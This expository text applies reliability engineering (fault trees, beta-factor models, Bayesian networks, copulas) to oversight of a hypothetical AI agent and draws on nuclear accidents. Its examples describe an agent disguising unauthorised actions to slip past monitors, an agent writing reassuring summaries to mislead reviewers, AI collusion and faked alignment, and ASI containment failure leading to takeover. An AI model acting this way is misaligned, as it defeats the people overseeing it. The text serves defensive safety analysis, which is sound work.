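The company should now expect two harmful actions a year instead of one. Adding the cut sets like this is called the rare-event approximation, because it ignores the chance that two of them happen together. Here, both would happen in the same action once in 1,000 years, so the exact total is 1.999 a year. The approximation never underestimates the total for the listed cut sets, and it is badly wrong only when they are likely. For example, two independent cut sets with a probability of 50% each add up to 100%, but the probability that at least one happens is 75%.

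The analyst has to simplify the logic before putting in numbers because L appears three times in the tree. Someone who treated the three brackets as independent would calculate 10.09% for each and 1.03 actions a year in total, about half the right answer. Testing the safeguards separately would hardly help either, because the unreliable log raises each one's failure rate only from 10% to 10.09%.

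The cut sets also show how much a fourth safeguard would help. Suppose it fails 1 time in 10. If it reads the same log, it lowers the total from 2 actions a year to 1.1. If it monitors the agent's network traffic directly instead of the log, it lowers the total to 0.2, because both combinations then require it to fail too.

### Two measures of importance

An importance measure quantifies how much one event contributes to the total risk, or how much the risk would change if that event changed. Two common measures give very different results for the company's safeguards.

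The Birnbaum measure of a failure is the probability of the top event if that failure is certain, minus the probability if it is impossible. If logging always failed, all 1,000 unauthorised actions would get through each year, compared with 1 if it never failed, a difference of 999. For the monitor, the corresponding figures are about 11 and 1, a difference of about 10.

The Fussell–Vesely measure is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given event. The software company PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* explains that this measure, unlike Birnbaum's, is calculated from the minimal cut sets.

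| Event | Probability | Birnbaum (actions a year) | Fussell–Vesely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action | 1/1,000 | 1,999 | 100% |
| Logging failure | 1/1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| Failure of the monitor, the reviewer or the emergency stop | 1/10 each | 10 each | 50% each |

The Fussell–Vesely shares add up to far more than 100% because every cut set contains several events. Logging and the monitor each have a share of about half, but the risk is about 100 times more sensitive to the probability of a logging failure than of a monitor failure. The Birnbaum measure gives this sensitivity, which doesn't depend on how likely the event itself is. Multiplying it by the event's probability and dividing by the total of two actions a year gives the Fussell–Vesely share, which is 999 × 1/1,000 ÷ 2 for logging and 10 × 1/10 ÷ 2 for the monitor.

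The Fussell–Vesely measure helps decide what to improve. Perfect logging or a perfect monitor would each lower the total from 2 actions a year to 1, and halving either failure rate would lower it to 1.5. The company should therefore choose whichever improvement is cheaper. Neither can bring the total below 1 on its own. Training the agent to start half as many unauthorised actions would halve the whole risk, to 1 action a year.

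The Birnbaum measure is more useful for deciding which components must not get worse. If the logging failure rate rose by one percentage point, 10 more actions would get through each year. The same rise in the monitor's failure rate would let through one more action every ten years. On average, 2.7 actions would get through during a day without logging, compared with 0.03 during a day without the monitor. It would therefore make sense to stop the agent whenever the log is down, but not whenever the monitor is down.

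The Birnbaum measure also shows which estimate most needs checking. If logging actually fails for 1 task in 100, the company should expect about 11 harmful actions a year, and the logging combination would account for 91% of them.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Fault trees became central to nuclear safety through the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had to estimate the chance that a reactor's core would melt. The team couldn't measure this rate from past accidents, because US commercial reactors of the types studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record was too short to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year from 1 in 20,000. The chance of no melt in 200 reactor-years is 82% at the higher rate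 and 99% at the lower one.

Rasmussen had proposed fault trees in 1972 to a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the adviser was persuaded but troubled. The team used event trees to set out thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. These estimates drew on data about pumps, pipes and valves and on the likelihood of mistakes by operators and maintenance staff, so the team could make them even for systems that had never failed as a whole.

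The work took three years and 70 person-years of effort, and cost about $4 million. The estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. In the executive summary, the NRC put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as its figure for a meteorite.

Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, especially this summary. The NRC therefore set up a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound, arguing that event trees and fault trees can't be fundamentally flawed because they only implement logic.

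They objected to what the team had put into the trees. Some probability distributions were based on a few data points, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody had found an adequate way to quantify common-cause failures. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, although the designs differed.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions, but they were certain that a factor of 5 understated the uncertainty. One error that made the figure too high was ignoring operators' ability to improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done during a fire. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, disagreed in part. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably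 too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. That limit is very narrow for an event with no record, and EPRI's funders had a stake in the answer.

Since no list of scenarios can be complete, Lewis and colleagues asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that whatever they had left out contributed little to the risk. The group disagreed about whether the study had done this. Some members thought that missing accident sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, but another member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a reactor.

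In January 1979, the NRC accepted the criticism (NRC, 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. However, it supported wider use of the method and allowed its staff to compare accident sequences where the data were good enough. Such comparisons had already proved useful. The study had found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor, and the problem had been fixed at the affected reactors by the time of the review.

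A ranking can be right even when the total is wrong, since an error that makes every estimate five times too low doesn't change their order. Rankings are less reliable when an omission affects some events more than others. If the company's analyst had left out the log, the monitor's Fussell–Vesely share would have been 100% instead of 50%, and logging wouldn't have been ranked at all.

### What Three Mile Island showed

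On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling.

Lewis and colleagues had noted that the Reactor Safety Study identified all three kinds of event as important contributors to the risk: transients (disturbances that require a shutdown), small losses of coolant and human error. They had also complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. The accident supports the study's account of where the danger lay, and shows that identifying dangers correctly doesn't help much unless someone acts on the findings.

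The accident fits the study's numbers less well. By 1979 the industry had several hundred reactor-years of experience. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years would be 2%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it would be about 10%. A single accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, but it makes the wider uncertainty the review group called for look reasonable.

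The emergency cooling also worked until the operators turned it down. A fault tree that included only equipment failures would miss this, so the analyst has to add the operators' action as an event and estimate its probability, which depends on what their instruments show. The sociologist Charles Perrow put more weight on interactions that nobody in the control room could have followed.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after this accident. NASA had stopped making such calculations early in the Apollo programme, when one gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful mission. It resumed them only after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

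### A fault tree for an AI catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies fault tree analysis to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the model, the ASI develops from a "seed" AI, which creates a more intelligent successor, which does the same in turn. The top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, that the ASI causes after gaining enough power to dominate the world. An AND gate joins two main branches, and each branch needs three conditions.

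| The ASI gains a decisive advantage | The ASI acts unsafely |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People build a seed AI | The AI doesn't make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the ASI from acting on its goals |

All six conditions are necessary, so at this level the tree has a single minimal cut set, and preventing any one condition would prevent the catastrophe. If each had an independent probability of 50%, the top event would have a probability of 1/64. But the conditions are not independent. Barrett and Baum mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an ASI that already had a decisive advantage. If he is right, the last condition is almost certain once the first branch has happened, and the probability of the top event doubles to about 1/32.

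The choice of top event matters even more. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future isn't a catastrophe in itself. If that loss of control were the top event, the tree would need only the first branch, and the probability would be 1/8 with each condition at 50%.

Lower in the tree, the seed AI could have a new design, emulate a whole human brain or be of some other type. Brain emulation would require successfully scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum also draw arrows from each possible intervention to the events it might influence. For instance, boards that review risky research might work better against brain-inspired AI than against AI that emerges from existing computer networks, because brain-inspired AI could require large dedicated projects.

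The choice of a single gate can greatly change a fault tree's result. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail "or" if the measures for containing a superintelligence fail. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent "and" escaping containment. If each barrier independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 19% with an OR gate and 1% with an AND gate. The AND gate fits their scenario better, because the measures for containing a superintelligence matter only if the AI becomes one.

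In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave the gate types undecided and label them "AND/OR?". Four kinds of safety measure might go into a seed AI before it starts improving itself, such as giving it safe goals or keeping its goals stable. Nobody knows whether any one of them would be enough or all four are necessary. If each fails half the time independently, the chance that this part of the defence fails is 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the logic its own probability. Equal weights would produce an average of 50%, which hides how far apart the two results are, so it would be better to report both.

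Barrett and Baum don't put numbers on the tree, because many of the quantities are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They hope that others will do this, and argue that ASI risk is similar enough to other technological risks for established methods to work. Their decision to wait is consistent with what Lewis and colleagues had recommended for reactors. Lewis and colleagues wrote that where data are inadequate, analysts can still use the trees to set out how accidents might unfold, but should state the limits of their knowledge and feel no pressure to quantify what can't be quantified. The most useful result of Barrett and Baum's tree is probably the open gates, because these identify a question about safety measures that matters more than any single probability.

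### Order, time, loops and missing causes

A fault tree can represent a shared cause, such as the log, if the analyst includes it, but standard trees cannot represent several other features of real failures.

A standard fault tree does not represent the order of events. If a smoke alarm's battery dies an hour after the alarm has woken everyone, an AND gate still counts the fire and the dead battery as a disaster. Some extended fault trees have gates that require a particular sequence, but these make the calculation harder.

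The fault tree also leaves out time. A logging failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the log skips single tasks at random, or that it works for 999 days and then fails for a whole day. The expected number of harmful actions is the same in both cases, but in the second, the extra actions all happen on one day in almost three years, when somebody could notice the outage and stop the agent. A tree with fixed probabilities can't distinguish these cases or show a reviewer becoming less attentive each year.

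A fault tree cannot contain loops, because every branch has to end in basic events. Suppose an unauthorised action that gets through can switch off the log, making it easier for later ones to get through. The top event would then be one of its own causes. The analyst could draw a separate tree for each successive action, but would have to decide in advance how many to include.

Like event trees, standard fault trees allow only two outcomes for each event. Lewis and colleagues called the method a "straitjacket" for cases such as fires, which vary in how serious they become and how soon someone puts them out.

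Finally, the tree contains only the causes someone thought of. Barrett and Baum add boxes labelled "other" in many places, which serve the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's extra category. A shared cause that nobody listed is harder to notice because accurate figures for each event don't reveal it, as in the example of the car and the bus.

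## Failures that share a cause

An analyst who can identify a shared cause, such as the log in the company's fault tree, can draw it as an event and include it in the calculation. But analysts discover many shared causes only after an accident. The monitor and the reviewer might have learned from the same examples of bad behaviour, or one engineer might have made the same mistake in setting up all three safeguards. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, lets analysts allow for such causes without identifying them.

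### The beta-factor model

The model splits each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that defeat all the safeguards at once. The rest, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect one safeguard only. Suppose there are n safeguards and each fails with a total probability of q. All of them fail if a shared cause strikes, which has a probability of βq, or if each one fails for reasons of its own:

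P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The result is approximate because it ignores small overlaps between the two kinds of failure.

Now take the company's AI agent again, without the logging failure, and suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1:

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 ≈ 0.0107

About 10.7 of the agent's 1,000 unauthorised actions a year now get through instead of 1, although each safeguard still fails 1 time in 10.

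| β | Actions a year that pass three safeguards | Actions a year that pass four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The row for β = 0.01 matches the earlier result with the log, because a log that fails for 1 task in 1,000 accounts for about 1% of each safeguard's failures. At β = 0.1, a fourth safeguard of the same kind achieves almost nothing, because the shared causes alone let through 10 actions a year however many such safeguards the company adds. Better maintenance may also help little. Halving the rate of failures specific to each safeguard, from 9% to 4.5%, would reduce the total only from 10.7 to 10.1 actions a year, while halving β would reduce it to 5.9.

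β is hard to estimate. An operator with many identical pumps can count from repair records how often several failed together. The company can't do the same with its safeguards, because nobody notices an action that passes all three. It could instead plant harmless imitations of unauthorised actions. Out of 1,000 of these, all three safeguards should miss about 1 if they fail independently and about 11 if β is 0.1, so a test of this size would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart. But it would cover only the tricks the testers thought of.

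The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard or none. More detailed versions assign separate fractions to causes that defeat two safeguards, three safeguards and so on, but they need more of the data that is already scarce.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan shows how a shared cause can disable backup equipment. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami around 14 metres high reached the site. The operator had prepared for about 6 metres. Many of the generators and electrical panels were in basements, and the water disabled them. The cores of three reactors melted.

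Suppose each of two generators fails to run 1 time in 100. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. Years of monthly tests could support the 1 in 100 figure without providing any information about floods. The earthquake cut off the grid supply, which made the generators necessary, and also caused the wave that destroyed them.

One generator, cooled by air instead of seawater and placed somewhere drier, kept running and helped to save two other reactors. Two more air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but they were useless because the water had reached the panels that connected them. The operator had varied the type and location of its generators, but lost most of the benefit because of a part they shared with the rest.

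### A small Bayesian network

Shared causes often weaken safeguards without defeating them completely. A Bayesian network can represent this partial weakening. It is a graph without loops in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it.

Suppose the agent disguises 200 of its 1,000 unauthorised actions a year, for example by splitting a large transfer of records into many small ones. Each safeguard misses 30% of the disguised actions and 5% of the plain ones. The network has one node for disguise, with arrows to the monitor, the reviewer and the emergency stop. No arrows connect the safeguards, so once an analyst knows whether an action is disguised, one safeguard's failure gives no further information about the others.

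| | Disguised | Plain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised actions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the monitor | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Also missed by the reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Also missed by the emergency stop | 5.4 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

Each safeguard still fails on 100 actions in 1,000 when tested alone. But the reviewer misses 20% of the actions the monitor missed, and the emergency stop misses 27.5% of the actions both missed, because the earlier safeguards have already caught the easy cases. As a result, 5.5 actions a year get past all three safeguards, instead of the 1 expected if their failures were independent.

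The network can also be used to infer a shared cause from the failures it produces. Before anyone checks an action, the chance that it is disguised is 20%. This rises to 60% if the monitor misses the action, and to 90% if the reviewer misses it too. An investigator who finds that one safeguard missed an action can therefore estimate how likely the others were to miss it.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total from 5.5 to about 1.6, a far larger reduction than in the beta-factor model, because disguise only makes failure more likely, whereas the shared cause in that model makes it certain. Deciding whether to add another layer therefore requires knowing how the layers fail together, and a single figure for β isn't enough.

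### A network for AI cyber thresholds

Several AI developers have promised to take extra precautions once a model's hacking abilities cross some threshold. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examined these promises and found mostly yes-or-no cut-offs, with undefined terms such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. They propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a system has crossed the threshold and update it as test results and incident reports come in.

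Their worked example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Some nodes describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as the email filter. The arrows lead to a final node for whether an employee opens the malicious email. In one experiment that could inform such nodes, an AI system researched its targets and wrote to them. People clicked on 54% of its messages, about the same as for human experts and well above the 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Progress in AI can therefore change several nodes at once, with some changes raising the risk and others lowering it, and a network can include both effects when estimating the result.

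An analyst could use a finished network to see which capability would raise the risk most if it improved unexpectedly, or which defence would lower the risk most. The phishing network isn't finished. Jackson and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't use it to estimate the total risk.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits of Bayesian networks. In practice, the networks often reduce a step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, and security firms may exaggerate threats in their reports because they make money from countering them. There is no standard method for turning a test score into a probability, and no set of past disasters against which to check the result. Someone also has to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. Jackson and colleagues still count the ability to give meaningful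 results from scarce data as an advantage of Bayesian networks. This is only partly true, because a network combines expert guesses consistently but still gives a poor answer if the guesses are poor.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, adds that a standard network can't contain loops. It can show better attacks leading to better defences, but it can't also show those defences leading to new attacks through a path back to the same node. The tables of conditional probabilities can also grow exponentially. Even so, Jackson and colleagues consider the usual assumption of independence hard to defend, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They warn that representing such links can introduce new numbers so uncertain that they cancel the benefit of including the links.

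### Copulas

The analyst who draws a Bayesian network has to decide what causes what, and Touzet and colleagues point out that this is a strong assumption and hard to check. A copula avoids it. A copula is a function that combines the separate probabilities of two or more events into a joint probability, without any claim about causes:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

Suppose the monitor and the reviewer each fail in the worst 10% of their moments. The chance that both fail together is then C(0.1, 0.1). If their bad moments are unrelated, C multiplies the two numbers and gives 1%. If they always coincide, C takes the smaller of the two numbers and gives 10%.

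The analyst has to choose a shape for the dependence between these extremes. The Gaussian copula is based on the bell curve. The Clayton copula, which in its simplest form is C(u, v) = 1/(1/u + 1/v − 1), makes very bad moments more likely to coincide than the Gaussian does. In the table, both have the same overall strength of association, with a Kendall's tau (a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) of 1/3.

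| Copula | Both in their worst 10% | Both in their worst 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| Clayton, simplest form | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| Complete dependence | 10% | 1% |

For moderately bad moments, the Clayton figure is less than twice the Gaussian one. For very bad moments, it is almost four times the Gaussian figure and fifty times what independence would give. The choice between the two copulas therefore matters most for very bad moments, but ordinary operating data contain too few of these to be much help in choosing. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for cases such as correlated failures among AI agents, and also list the difficulty of choosing the right one as a drawback.

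### Programs written separately

N-version programming is meant to prevent shared failures through separate development. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on independently written programs also failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

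Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and each version went through one million tests. According to the embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle, many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the assumption that the versions failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) confirmed in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions were extremely reliable but that joint failures were much more common than expected.

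Even a small number of joint failures would be strong evidence against independence, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each version failed on 1 input in 10,000, two independent versions would fail together on 1 in 100 million. The 27 versions form 351 pairs, so a million tests should produce only three or four joint failures in total.

Nobody has to copy anyone else's mistake for this to happen, because some inputs are harder than others. Let d be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability d², and across all inputs:

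average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

Multiplying the failure rates gives only the first term. The second term is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In the small network's example of disguised actions, d is 0.3 for a fifth of the actions and 0.05 for the rest, so its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01. The monitor and the reviewer therefore both fail on 0.1² + 0.01 = 2% of actions, which is the 20 in 1,000 shown in the table.

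Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem their programmers had worked on. A single experiment can't establish β for other software, but it shows that using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent failures.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use language models to check other language models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing results from two sets of multiple-choice tests. One set covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

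In the smaller group of models this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. In the larger group the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, buying the two best models on the market will give a company less protection than it might expect.

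Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would cluster on them too. The official answer is also sometimes wrong, in which case two models that agree on a "wrong" answer may both be right. More importantly, the 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, whereas β concerns how often they fail together.

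*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a difficult test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if every model had got 80% of the questions wrong, independent errors would be expected to produce only about three such questions. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a benchmark on which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were independent and each was right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The paper attributes the poor result to correlated errors. The 87% figure supports this, but a majority vote can also be less accurate than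 the best model because many of the other models are weak.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This helps someone who wants a correct answer only if they know which model to believe. Not knowing which one to believe matters less with monitors, because a company can choose to stop an action if any one of them gives a warning.

When one model judges another, shared mistakes distort the score. For example, a judge might answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly and mark other models by its own answers. A weaker model answers 60 correctly and gets 40 wrong, including all 20 that the judge gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge marks those answers as correct and reports a score of 72 instead of 60. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, and the 10 it gets wrong are all among the judge's 20. The judge marks the model's correct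 answers to the other 10 as wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 6 questions, the judge marks those as correct and reports 86 instead of 90.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. Overrating is the greater worry for oversight, because the judge accepts mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against answers known to be right.

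They also simulated employers that use language models to screen job applications. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Not all of this gap comes from errors, because models may correctly agree that someone is unsuited to a job.

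These results, which come from exam questions and job applications, make independence a poor default assumption for AI monitors, but they don't provide a failure rate for monitors that watch for unauthorised actions. To measure that rate, a company would have to run something like the test with planted actions on its own combination of models.

### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Several AI developers describe their approach to safety as defence in depth, meaning multiple layers of protection, any one of which could prevent a disaster if the others failed. Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how far such layers share weaknesses. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

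To see which case is closer, they compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, mostly through training, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers won't bear the extra cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A system learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a system misbehave broadly.
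- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A system carries the lessons of its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People rate the system's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
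| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter the system's internal representations | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result | 2 |

The overlap is largest among human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, which are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two, so on this list, adding those two to human feedback guards against none of the five. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one condition, dangerous generalisation. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which would probably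 produce less capable systems for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table doesn't always match their discussion. In the table, neither deception nor collusion is a failure condition for iterated amplification, but in the discussion they describe it as possibly prone to both. Counting both would give it four failure conditions instead of two. For Scientist AI, the table lists extreme capabilities as unclear, but Dung and Mai count them as a failure condition in the discussion.

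The larger difficulty is that counting shared failure conditions doesn't measure how strongly the failures are correlated. Dung and Mai define a failure condition as one where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, which could be 5% or 95%. All three safeguards in the small network had the same weakness, but together they let through 5.5 actions a year, compared with 100 for one safeguard alone. The count also gives likely and unlikely conditions the same weight.

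These techniques may not be separate layers either. A monitor and a reviewer can each stop an action on their own, but human feedback and AI feedback both adjust the same model, so if one fails, the other may not provide a second barrier. Multiplying their failure probabilities would then be wrong even if they had no failure condition in common. Dung and Mai note that some of the seven techniques may not be compatible, and that nobody has yet built debate into a leading model.

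The analysis leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a badly trained system, though the paper describes them as promising because they differ from training. It therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the warning that the risk of catastrophe may be much higher than it seems. Developers who rely only on the cheap training methods have less protection than the number of methods suggests. Whether monitoring makes up for this depends partly on whether the monitors are language models with the same blind spots.

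Shared conditions are worse than the small network suggests because they don't vary from case to case. The agent's disguises vary from action to action, so the company can expect most actions to be undisguised. But if checking work turns out to be no easier than doing it, that will be true for every developer on every day, with no easy cases to offset the hard ones.

### When another layer is worth its cost

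Layers don't have to be independent to be useful. If any one layer can stop an action, a new layer reduces the expected number that get through by:

(number getting through now) × (1 − chance that the new layer fails on those actions)

Correlation between failures makes extra layers less useful, but it is not a reason to remove them. Adding a layer never lets more actions through, unless it weakens the existing layers, for example by making the reviewer less careful. Even with β = 0.1, the company's three safeguards let through 10.7 actions a year, while the monitor alone would let through 100.

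The second factor in the formula determines how much diversity is worth. Suppose that each action that gets through costs the company €50,000 and that β is 0.1. A fourth safeguard of the same kind stops about 0.7 actions a year and saves €33,000. One that also fails 1 time in 10, but shares no causes of failure with the others, stops about 9.7 and saves €483,000. Even if it failed half the time, it would save about €268,000. If β were zero, only 1 action a year would get past the first three safeguards, and either kind of safeguard with a 10% failure rate would save €45,000, so the company should buy the cheaper one.

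Dung and Mai similarly conclude that researchers should often prioritise a less reliable technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. In the small network, for example, a fourth safeguard might specialise in disguised actions, missing only 10% of them but 30% of the plain ones. It would miss 26% of all unauthorised actions, compared with the usual 10%. Yet it would lower the total from 5.5 actions a year to about 0.6, while a safeguard with the usual weakness would lower it to 1.6.

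Removing a known shared cause may be cheaper than adding diversity. The operator at Fukushima, for example, could have moved the electrical panels to higher ground. For software, diversity used to be too expensive, since N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun to experiment with them. But versions written by one model, or by several similar ones, may share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people.

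Extra monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 100, and that the company stops a task whenever any monitor objects. With one monitor, the company needlessly interrupts about 10,000 of its million tasks a year. With 15 monitors whose false alarms are independent, it interrupts about 140,000. The number is lower if the monitors tend to wrongly flag the same tasks, but such similar monitors may well also miss the same unauthorised actions.

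## Control loops and the failure of oversight

An oversight system consists of the people, software and institutions that watch another system and can correct or stop it. The calculations so far have treated the company's monitor, reviewer and emergency stop as parts with a failure rate, like pumps. But a monitor's failure is harder to notice than a pump's, which eventually causes a visible leak. A failed monitor sends the company fewer alerts, and so would a working monitor if the agent had started to behave better.

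Suppose the monitor used to stop 900 unauthorised actions a year and now stops 450.

| | Unauthorised actions | Share the monitor stops | Stopped | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Now, if the agent has improved | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| Now, if the monitor has got worse | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 550 |

The company can count only the actions that the monitor stops. That count halves in both cases, while the number of missed actions halves in one and rises more than fivefold in the other. The company could distinguish the two cases by planting test actions, but it has little reason to do so if it takes the falling count as good news.

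An AI system can also affect what its overseers see. For example, an AI agent often writes the summary that its reviewer reads. If training rewards the agent whenever a reviewer approves its work, the agent may learn to write reassuring summaries instead of accurate ones. The reviewer's failure rate then depends on the agent as well as the reviewer, and it can rise when the company installs a more capable agent.

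### Accidents as inadequate control

In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident happens because the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which she calls safety constraints. This can happen even when no part breaks.

In this theory, a system consists of control loops. A controller (a person, program or organisation) sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, meaning its beliefs about what the process is doing and how it will respond.

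A driver reverses towards a wall at one metre per second, watching a camera whose picture arrives half a second late. The car is always half a metre closer to the wall than it looks. The camera meets its specification, the brakes are sound and the driver reacts promptly to the picture, but the car still hits the wall. The driver's process model is wrong, and the feedback arrives too late to correct it.

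Barrett and colleagues chose this theory for their study of AI because it treats safety as a matter of keeping control. They argue that older methods work best on systems that behave predictably and don't learn. They also point out that engineers have applied the theory to organisations, where a chief executive has to control thousands of people who together know far more. This comparison is only partly encouraging, since they add that AI systems may differ from a workforce in their speed and in the scale on which they could deceive.

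### The four steps of STPA

Leveson built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this theory to look for hazards before an accident. It has four steps, illustrated here with the reviewer who checks the company's AI agent.

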